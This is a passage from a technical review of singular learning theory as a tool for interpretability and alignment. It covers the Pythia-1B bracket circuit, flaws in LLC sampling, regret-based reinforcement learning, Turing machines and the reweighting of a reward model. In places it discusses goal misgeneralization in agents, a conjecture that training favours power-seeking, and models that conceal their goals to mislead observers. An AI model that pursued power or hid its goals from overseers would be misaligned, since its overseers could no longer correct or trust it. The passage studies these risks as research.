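The method also takes a lot of compute. Computing the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes (runs of the model on one sample), or around 500 times the compute used to train the model. The researchers expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the compute needed for efficient training rises with roughly the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure one saved copy of the model rises roughly in proportion to model size. They have not yet shown that the whole procedure works on a large model.

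### A prediction about physical data

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made another prediction that could be tested by retraining. They trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on 16-by-16 grids of occupied and empty sites. Every grid *percolates*, meaning that a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. The model fills in a grid one site at a time, so to produce a percolating grid it has to recognise the critical sites, those that must be occupied for a path to still reach the top.

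The training grids had a density parameter that ranged from 0.35 to 0.6. The overall susceptibility to density mostly showed how well the model had adapted to the whole mixture. When the researchers counted only the loss at critical sites, the susceptibility was highest at low density throughout training. They inferred that sparse grids make percolation easier to learn. When they retrained the model on mixtures that favoured sparse or dense grids, the models that saw more sparse grids did learn faster.

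The researchers made a prediction about training data and then tested it, which is still uncommon in this literature. Someone might have guessed the result without the measurement, though, since a sparse grid has fewer alternative paths and each link in the path matters more. The study also isn't fully independent of the programme. Hitchcock did the work at the University of Melbourne and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and has since joined Resolution. In a second, descriptive experiment on a model of colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at about the point in training when the model learned to handle collisions.

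### From millions of parameters to billions

Timaeus and its collaborators have also taken these measurements in larger models. In their compression experiments, Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* found that the token groups from Pythia-14M stayed coherent when the researchers measured their susceptibilities in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

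So the measurements are feasible at this scale, and some results are consistent across models and methods, but this doesn't show that a change in geometry corresponds to the formation of a particular algorithm. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, point out that earlier estimates in models this large concerned either whole models or components whose roles nobody had established independently. They set out to compare such estimates with independently established component roles.

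### An independent circuit in Pythia-1B

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position in the text separately. That makes 144 components. Its developers released copies of the model from 154 points in training. Ji and colleagues measured every component in every copy, 22,176 combinations in all.

The researchers studied a task with a known correct algorithm, in which the model reads a string of four kinds of nested brackets and predicts the right closing bracket. The algorithm keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closes the most recent one. By the end of training, Pythia-1B did this only moderately well, with the right answer at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. When the researchers considered only the four closing brackets,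 the model ranked the right one highest at 86% of the positions.

The researchers first identified a circuit without using any geometry. They removed components one at a time, traced where information went, and assigned 26 components to five stages:

1. Encode the current bracket.
2. Update the stack.
3. Read which type of bracket has to be closed.
4. Turn that type into the matching closing bracket.
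5. Shape the final prediction.

In a test of this account on new strings, removing the 24 directions that represent the stack from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model uses this representation of the stack.

Knowing the circuit, they could compare two curves for each component. One is its causal effect, which is how much the model's predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. The other is its *Fisher trace*, which adds up how steeply the loss rises in every direction when the component's parameters move slightly. If the geometry of the loss reflects the model's mechanism, a component's Fisher trace should rise as its causal effect grows.

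### A trend that most components share

The two curves tended to change together. After controlling for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the stage of training, the median rank correlation between their changes from one saved copy of the model to the next was 0.51. A value of 1 would mean that the changes ranked in exactly the same order by size, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, and a second set of strings gave similar results.

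Most of this agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. The table compares three geometric measurements. The first two columns of numbers show how closely changes in each measurement tracked a component's own causal effect and the typical causal effect across all components. The last column covers only the bracket circuit.

| Measurement | Own effect | Typical effect of all components | Own effect, 26 circuit components only |
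|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

A component's Fisher trace followed the typical curve for the model about as well as it followed the component's own curve. Some of the signal was specific, since for 82% of components the trace matched the component's own curve better than it matched most others. But a developer who saw one component's trace rise would have learned more about the whole model than about that component. One reason is that the trace depends on the rest of the network. When Ji and colleagues mixed weights from different copies of the model to find what drove the changes in the trace, the component's own weights accounted for only 21% of them. The rest came from the parts that feed into the component and the parts that use its output.

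The *gain Fisher* looks much better, but that is nearly guaranteed by what it measures, which is how much the predictions change when someone turns a component's output slightly up or down. Removing the component is the same intervention at full strength. The result is useful because a small, harmless change can apparently substitute for complete removal, but it depends little on SLT.

Of the three measures, the count of constrained directions is the closest to a learning coefficient, and the only one that failed on the circuit. It tracked changes fairly well in the other 118 components (0.47) but hardly at all in the 26 that the researchers had shown to matter for the task. They explain that once a circuit component had formed, it mostly grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained. A one-parameter example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's output is $s\theta$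 plus random noise of variance 1, and training has set $\theta$ to 1. Setting $\theta$ to zero changes the predictions by $s^2/2$, which is 0.5 if $s$ is 1 and 50 if $s$ is 10. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for any nonzero $s$, so it can show that a component is doing something but not how much it matters.

Measuring components separately also missed their combined effect. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Evidently, when one head was removed, the others compensated. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked the sum of their individual effects (0.71) but not their joint effect (0.03).

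SLT could in principle help here. Ji and colleagues give the example $f = a + b - ab$, with both parameters at 1. Setting either parameter to zero leaves $f$ at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Near the trained setting, the squared error has the form $u^2v^2$, the same singular loss as in the two-weight linear network. Neither parameter is constrained by itself, but the pair has a learning coefficient of 1/2. In Pythia-1B, a measure of how pairs of components interact beyond ordinary curvature correlated weakly with the extra effect of removing both. The median correlation was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs, and the result held on three new sets of strings.

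The study is also limited to one model and one artificial task, and the researchers analyzed the training run after it had finished. They compared changes over the same interval, so they did not test whether geometry could predict later changes. In the final model, a component's estimated LLC correlated reasonably well with its importance on artificial strings (0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The natural-text sample had only 177 scored positions, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it. When they measured distances in parameter space in different units, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. In theory the LLC doesn't depend on the choice of units, but an estimate made at a finite distance does.

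### Whether the estimate is more than curvature

Curvature is a much older idea than SLT, and researchers already use Fisher information to judge which parameters matter. Ji and colleagues therefore calculated what the LLC estimate would be if the loss were a simple bowl or valley, with no higher-order geometry. For one component the answer is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1 + s\mu_i}$$

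where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, and $s$ is larger when the sampler penalises a rise in loss more heavily or lets the parameters spread further. If $s\mu_i$ is 99, the direction adds 0.495 to the estimate, close to the 1/2 that a fully constrained direction contributes in a regular model. If it is 0.01, the direction adds only 0.005. When $s$ is small the estimate is therefore proportional to the Fisher trace, and when $s$ is large it counts constrained directions. David MacKay described twice this sum in 1992, as the effective number of well-determined parameters.

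The researchers then compared this formula with the real loss, using only perturbations that left the model's predictions nearly unchanged. For these perturbations, the first correction beyond curvature typically made up about 0.03% of the estimate. In the final copy of the model, ranking components by estimated LLC gave almost exactly the same order as ranking by Fisher trace (a correlation of 0.997).

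This is a serious problem for the claim that the estimates detect singular geometry, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong. Flat directions are a form of degeneracy, and SLT describes them correctly. But for single components of this model, curvature would have given practically the same measurements. The count of constrained directions also never levelled off, whereas a learning coefficient is supposed to be the value at which such a count settles. The count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in $s$, because the curvatures decrease gradually, with no gap between constrained and free directions. Vaintrob's objection about large weight matrices applies here too, and the results fit his thermodynamic reading of the estimates.

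SLT's supporters can reply that the researchers looked only at very small perturbations, where almost any smooth loss resembles a parabola. With larger perturbations, which let the sampler move each weight by about 40% of its typical size, the estimates for two early MLPs were 34% and 44% above the curvature-only value at step 2,000, about when the circuit was forming. But perturbations of that size also changed the model's predictions noticeably. Across all components, the correction beyond curvature mostly followed another shared trend and gave little information about how much a component mattered.

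### How far the sampler travels

The most damaging findings concern SGLD, the sampler used for nearly all published LLC estimates. The theory requires samples from the neighbourhood of the trained network. Ji and colleagues checked how far the samples were from the trained network in Pythia-1B, using five single components and the full model at four points in training. The last column gives the bracket loss of the full model at the end of training, which was 1.38 before sampling.

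| Sampler settings | Median movement, relative to typical weight size | Runs that ended with predictions preserved | Bracket loss during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, smaller step size | 2.96 times | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Weak pull towards the trained network | 4.76 times | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull | 0.08 times | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The random noise explains the large movements. At the smaller step size, 160 steps of noise alone move each weight by about 0.04, roughly three times the size of a typical weight in this model. With the weak pull, the loss rose to 10.56, close to the 10.83 a model would get by guessing evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. The sampler was no longer exploring the area around a trained network in any useful sense.

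Under the standard settings, the loss fell instead, and nearly all the LLC estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. The sampler had in effect trained the model further on brackets. This failure may be partly due to the task, since Pythia-1B learned from general text and was never at a minimum of the bracket loss. Estimates on general text start closer to a minimum and might be less affected, though the size of the random movements doesn't depend on the text.

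A stronger pull doesn't solve the problem. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions overwhelmed the influence of the loss, so the samples reflected little except the pull. The researchers concluded that they had to restrict the samples to the permitted region directly, as they did in their main measurements. They ran these checks only in Pythia-1B, so the results don't show that estimates in much smaller transformers fail in the same way.

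As Pythia-1B learned brackets, its second layer came to represent how far back the last unmatched opening bracket was. The SGLD estimates tracked the growth of this representation over training (median correlation 0.46 after the usual adjustments), even though the sampler travelled far from its starting point. None of the careful local measurements tracked it. However, the SGLD correlation reflected the long-run trend and almost vanished (0.02) for changes between consecutive checkpoints.

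Some of the early SGLD estimates may therefore have measured how a network breaks down under large disturbances rather than its learning coefficient. Changes in these estimates over training can still mark stages of learning. Repeating the small-transformer experiments with samples confined to the region where the network's predictions stay intact would show which stages reflect the local geometry that SLT describes.

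## Whether the theory can reach goals and agents

Even if researchers could accurately measure the local geometry of any network, the critics' objection that SLT has no term for a goal would remain. To answer it, researchers would have to connect what SLT measures to what a system is trying to do.

Such a bridge needs three things. The first is a *definition* of what it means for a network to have one goal and not another, stated in terms of what the network has learned. The second is *detection*, a procedure for finding out whether a particular network meets the definition, preferably before it acts on its goal. The third is *prediction*, an account of which goal a given training process is likely to produce. With such an account, CoinRun's developers could have worked out from the training levels alone that their agent would probably head for the wall.

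Developers could have one of these without the others. If they had only prediction, they could avoid bad training sets but could never check the result. If they had only a definition, they would know exactly what to worry about but have no way to look for it.

### Replacing loss with regret

Watanabe's theorems are about models that predict and don't cover agents that act. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many episodes of a task and earns rewards. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *regret* $G(w)$ of a parameter setting $w$ is how much less average reward its policy earns than the best available policy. Regret is a function of the parameters, so it has a landscape, as loss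 does.

The extension has to solve two problems. The first is that Bayesian learning works with probabilities, and rewards are not probabilities. Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory that treats a cost as minus the logarithm of a probability. Each setting $w$ then has a posterior weight proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from $n$ episodes. The second problem is that the episodes depend on which policy generated them. To use one policy's episodes as evidence about another, they weight each episode by how many times likelier the other policy was to generate it. If the first policy went left twice with probability 0.5 each time, and the other would have done so with probability 0.8 each time, the episode counts $(0.8/0.5)^2 = 2.56$ times.

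They then prove the same free energy formula as before, with regret in place of loss:

$$F_n \approx nG_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$$

A simple policy with some regret can therefore have more posterior weight than a complex policy with less regret. If the regrets differ by $\delta G$ and the learning coefficients by $\delta\lambda$, the policy with less regret starts to have more posterior weight at $n^*$ episodes, where $n^*/\log n^* = \delta\lambda/\delta G$.

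The theorem has conditions that limit its use for alignment. It requires that no episode earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same start. Suppose an agent can take 1 point for certain or toss a coin for 3 points or nothing. Tossing is the better policy, worth 1.5 points on average, but a lucky toss earns 3 and breaks the condition. The condition holds in deterministic environments if some setting of the network plays optimally, but most tasks that developers want agents to do involve some luck. For a policy that is only locally the best, such as a misaligned policy that earns slightly too little reward, the formula also needs a condition on variance that someone has to check case by case. The theorem also assumes that the policies that produced the data were fixed in advance. In real training, each version of the agent depends on the episodes that earlier versions played,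 so the extension brings SLT closer to reinforcement learning but does not fully cover it.

The experiment used a mouse looking for cheese in a square room of 121 cells. In some episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Earlier work had shown that an agent trained only with the cheese in the corner learns to go to the corner wherever the cheese is, which is a simpler version of the CoinRun result. When trained on a mixture of the two kinds of episode, the mouse typically went through distinct phases. The table gives the average estimated LLC in each phase over 25 training runs, in which the cheese could be anywhere in 60% of episodes.

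| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| One | Moves up or left at random, ignoring the cheese | 28 |
| Two | Goes to the top left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Three | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell and the estimated LLC rose sharply at each transition, as the theory predicts. With these coefficients, the formula gives a crossover at about 43,000 episodes if the regret gap between phases two and three is, say, 0.05, and at about 530,000 if the gap is 0.005.

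People had already seen reinforcement learning proceed in stages, so the rise in the LLC is the more specific success. It is still fairly weak evidence, because most measures of complexity would probably rise as the mouse learned to respond to more of its surroundings. The timing fits less well. Elliott and colleagues expected freely placed cheese to strengthen the incentive to leave phase one. But in the formula they fitted to their runs, the move to phase two comes about 69 training steps later for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of episodes with freely placed cheese. They also say that the relation between their posterior and ordinary training is an open problem.

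If training had stopped in phase two, the mouse would have been "misaligned" in their sense, because the designer might have wanted it to seek the cheese. But it isn't clear what that mouse wants. It could want the corner and pick up cheese on the way, or it could equally want the cheese but be unable to go down or right. Both mice would make the same moves, and an LLC of 126 doesn't favour either description. The LLC estimates also drifted down late in phase three while the policy hardly changed, so they can change while the behaviour, and presumably any goal behind it, stays nearly the same.

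The extension makes some progress on prediction, because it gives a reason to expect simple policies first and identifies what their advantage depends on. It doesn't provide a method of detection. The researchers sorted the policies into phases by comparing them, in all 14,520 possible situations, with descriptions that people had written. Regret, unlike loss, brings the designer's goal into the mathematics, but the extension doesn't define a goal that the agent has.

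Elliott and colleagues also suggest that gaining resources or control might be a simpler policy than many separate ones tailored to different tasks, and that training might therefore favour it even if it has somewhat higher regret. This would provide a testable mechanism for power-seeking, which has long been a worry. It is still a conjecture, since nobody has compared the learning coefficients of the two kinds of policy.

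Researchers could vary the reward or the starting positions and measure how the geometry changes. That would extend patterning, the method of choosing training data to produce a structure, to agents. So far Wang and Murfet have changed the data only once, at the start of training, but they plan a version that adjusts it during training. An agent would probably need that version, because its data change as it learns.

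### Programs as points in a space

A definition of a goal would presumably refer to both a system's actions and how it arrives at them. Testing such a definition on a large network is hard because nobody knows the network's whole algorithm. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose algorithms are completely known. A Turing machine follows a table of rules that specifies, for each state and symbol read, what to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

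Ordinary rule tables are separate points with nothing between them, so they have no local geometry. Murfet, Clift and Wallbridge solved this by allowing errors in how a machine reads its rules, and Murfet and Will Troiani later built a learning problem on the idea. Each entry in the table becomes a set of probabilities, and the machines near a given program are slightly unreliable versions of it. The loss is the average squared probability of a wrong answer. A correct program has zero loss, and the loss at nearby points shows which kinds of unreliability lead to wrong answers.

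In the main example, a machine reads a string made only of As and Bs or only of 0s and 1s, and must accept the string if it contains an A or a 0. Each machine has a start state, an accept state, a reject state and two spare states. The experiments covered 38,019 machines, all of them correct on the 28 test strings of up to three symbols. For each machine, the researchers made a table of susceptibilities with a row for every input and a column for every rule.

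They prove two theorems about such tables. The first concerns machines in which, after the start state, accepted strings pass through one group of states and rejected strings through a separate group. The part of the table that pairs accepted strings with the rules for the "reject" states then has rank at most 2, which means that every column is a mixture of the same two columns. This is because noise in one rule alone can't affect a run that never uses that rule. For a machine with one spare state on each side, this part of the table has 22 rows and 5 columns, so its rank could otherwise be as high as 5. The same limit applies to rejected strings and the rules for the "accept" states.

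The second theorem is about symmetry. Suppose that swapping A with 0 and B with 1 throughout a machine's rules, and perhaps swapping its two spare states as well, leaves the machine unchanged. If the inputs and the prior have the same symmetry, then applying the swap to the rows and columns of the machine's susceptibility table leaves the table unchanged too.

The estimated tables agreed with the limit on rank and with its converse, which the researchers have not proved. At least among these machines, a machine separates its runs if and only if some division of its states gives both low ranks, so the measurement picks out one feature of the algorithm perfectly. The researchers also constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect a type of error that curvature misses. The example shows that the method can in principle measure more than curvature, which was in doubt after the results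 from Pythia-1B, but the researchers designed it for that purpose.

These results concern algorithms, which don't match up one to one with goals. Two route planners can use an identical search procedure and differ only in the stored destination, which gives them different goals but almost the same algorithm. Two others can search for the same destination in quite different ways. In this comparison, separated runs and symmetries are features of the search procedure. Snikkers and colleagues work through explicit examples and don't offer a general definition even of internal structure.

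A slightly different question about the same machines would be closer to alignment: how to detect one that is right about every test string but wrong about some longer ones. For example, a machine that checks only the first three symbols for an A or a 0 is wrong about BBBA. Its loss is zero, like that of a machine that reads the whole string, so only the geometry around the machine or a test on a longer string could reveal the error. This is the CoinRun problem again, in a system small enough for researchers to check every answer.

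The Turing-machine work therefore meets the detection requirement, but only for features that someone has already defined, in very small programs. It doesn't define a goal or predict which program a learner will find. It may be most useful to the bridge as a way to test definitions. If an agent foundations researcher proposed that a goal is a certain pattern in a rule table, researchers could check that definition against thousands of known machines and would quickly find out if it was a bad one.

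### Changing what a reward model rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, and then train the assistant to earn high scores. The reward model is about the closest thing in current practice to a goal stored in parameters. It often has obvious faults, such as favoring long responses. In open collections of human preferences, people chose the longer of two responses 56–63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one.

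In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from correctness. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, the incorrect answer is in Hard comparisons, and the styles match in Normal comparisons. They estimated how extra weight on each of 74,508 training pairs would change the loss on each kind of comparison. They then calculated the weights that should raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones, and retrained the model with those weights. For the 5.3% of pairs whose weights were negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

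The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a benchmark that was not used to calculate the weights.

| Test | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 45 points to 17. In ordinary chat the gap disappeared, with both at about 66%. On code questions nothing changed, and accuracy on Hard stayed at 29%. A cruder scheme that reweighted pairs by length alone did far worse, so the susceptibilities reflected more than length. But the overall gain on Hard only roughly matches the best result of a rival method, which suppresses formatting features inside the finished model without retraining. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics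 processors. Another 8-billion-parameter reward model, whose developers curated 26 million pairs, scores 86.5% on Hard.

The most instructive result was a side effect on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal on these questions, but accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this type fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The procedure had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again, about two thirds of the lost accuracy returned and the gain on the Hard comparisons remained.

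This is a small case of Goodhart's law. The target consisted of three numbers, none of which measured harmless questions separately, and the procedure met it partly by worsening results on those questions. A finer target with fifteen numbers prevented this, but the gain on Hard fell to 10 points and the drop on RewardBench 2 grew from about 1 point to 4. Better control over training made the choice of target matter more, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument.

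The study takes its definition of bias from the benchmark's designers, not from SLT, and an ordinary benchmark score was enough to detect that bias. Ji and colleagues note more generally that SLT's measurements alone can't show which computation a change in geometry reflects.

The study's main contribution is to prediction. The researchers used calculations made around one trained model to work out how to change the data so that a new model would have different preferences. The same data weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 14 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 3 in a model from the Llama family. If that pattern holds, developers could calculate the weights on a small model and use them on a much larger one from the same family.

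Even here the prediction is loose. The researchers chose the target and the strength of the reweighting by trying several options and looking at benchmark results, including those on RewardBench 2. The changes were also far too large for the theory's small-change approximation to hold, and they say it is an empirical finding that the calculated direction still helped. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, although the target specified a lower loss there.

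A reward model isn't an agent either. Wang and colleagues call it "only an intermediate object". An assistant trained on a perfectly unbiased reward model could still learn a different goal that earns the same scores, as the CoinRun agent did even though its reward correctly favoured the coin. Wang and colleagues propose to target measurements of the assistant itself next, which would bring the method much closer to inner alignment.

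### Agents defined as learners

In her learning-theoretic agenda, first set out in 2018, Vanessa Kosoy uses the concepts of learning theory to define what an agent is. Her agenda is therefore the most serious challenge to the critics' view that learning and agency are separate subjects.

The central idea is a guarantee about regret, which is how much less an agent earns than it would by acting optimally in its environment. An agent that doesn't know at first what kind of environment it is in counts as a successful learner if, for every environment in some broad class, its average regret shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 points per play on average and another pays 0.4. A gambler who plays each 100 times and then sticks with the one that paid more usually loses about 20 points by exploring, or 0.002 per play over 10,000 plays. One who picks a machine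 at random and never switches loses 0.1 per play on average, however long the game lasts. On this approach, only the first gambler behaves like an agent that pursues points.

A guarantee of this kind is always relative to a goal and a class of environments. For levels where the coin can be anywhere, the CoinRun agent has no guarantee for the goal of getting the coin, but it might have one for the goal of reaching the wall. So the theory can distinguish two goals that fit the same training data by what the agent would do outside the training levels.

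Kosoy has also proposed a way to infer a system's goal. Roughly, the probability that an agent has the goal $U$ is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U \text{ as the agent does})}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest description of the goal. A goal scores well if it is simple and if few policies achieve it as well as the agent. Suppose that, over levels with the coin in random places, one random policy in a million reaches the wall as reliably as the CoinRun agent, while one in a hundred reaches the coin as reliably. The wall is then favoured by a factor of 10,000, unless the coin is a simpler goal by more than about 13 bits.

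This is a serious attempt at the definition that SLT lacks, but it doesn't yet provide a way to detect goals. The calculation requires knowing how the agent would behave on levels it has never seen, which is what developers want to find out, and no general method can compute $K(U)$. A model that concealed its goal would mislead anyone who could only observe its behavior. Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are another difficulty, and the failures that worry alignment researchers most are of this kind. If a door leads to treasure in some environments and to death in others, no agent can safely learn which by trying it, so a guarantee requires prior knowledge or outside help.

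If the random policies in Kosoy's formula come from drawing a network's parameters from its prior, the denominator is the share of parameter space where the regret, judged by $U$, is no higher than the agent's. This is the volume $V(\epsilon)$ that SLT studies, with regret in place of loss, and for small regret it shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. A learning coefficient calculated for each candidate goal would then be part of the evidence about which goal an agent has. The match is only formal, because someone would still have to supply the candidate goals and measure regret outside the training environments, but it suggests that the two theories could use each other's results.

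In a review of developmental interpretability, Kosoy called it one of the most interesting agendas in alignment because it tries to understand deep learning directly, has a powerful mathematical tool for doing so, and balances theory and experiment. She thought it might help connect theoretical and empirical research more widely, and might work well alongside her own programme.

Her first reservation is about the emphasis on phase transitions. She would focus on generalisation, whether or not it involves transitions. First, alignment methods have to generalise correctly, and developers need to know when they will. Second, if a theory of generalisation were universal, it might apply to people. Human behaviour comes from human values through a learning process, so someone who understood such processes well enough might be able to infer values from behaviour, or at least define values precisely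 enough to study them. This route from SLT to goals is more ambitious than anything in the experiments, and it depends on human learning being similar enough to machine learning.

She also thinks SLT lacks two important pieces. The first is a link between ideal Bayesian learning and a practical algorithm. The algorithm could be gradient descent, or a sampling method whose running time might depend on some geometric quantity, just as the amount of data needed depends on the learning coefficient. The second is an explanation of what makes neural networks special among singular models. Skalse and Murfet identified much the same gap when they discussed generalisation. Kosoy thinks that with both pieces, SLT would become the theory of deep learning, and possibly of learning in general.

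Neither piece exists for agents. Elliott and colleagues use Kosoy's agenda as an example of alignment theory whose guarantees assume that training gets close enough to an optimal, safe policy. Their result gives reason to doubt that assumption, because a learner with limited data can settle on a simpler policy that is neither optimal nor safe. Kosoy's agenda can be used to define what it would mean for that policy to have the wrong goal, but it doesn't predict which policy a neural network will learn. SLT has started to make such predictions in a room of 121 cells, where people can list the candidate policies beforehand.
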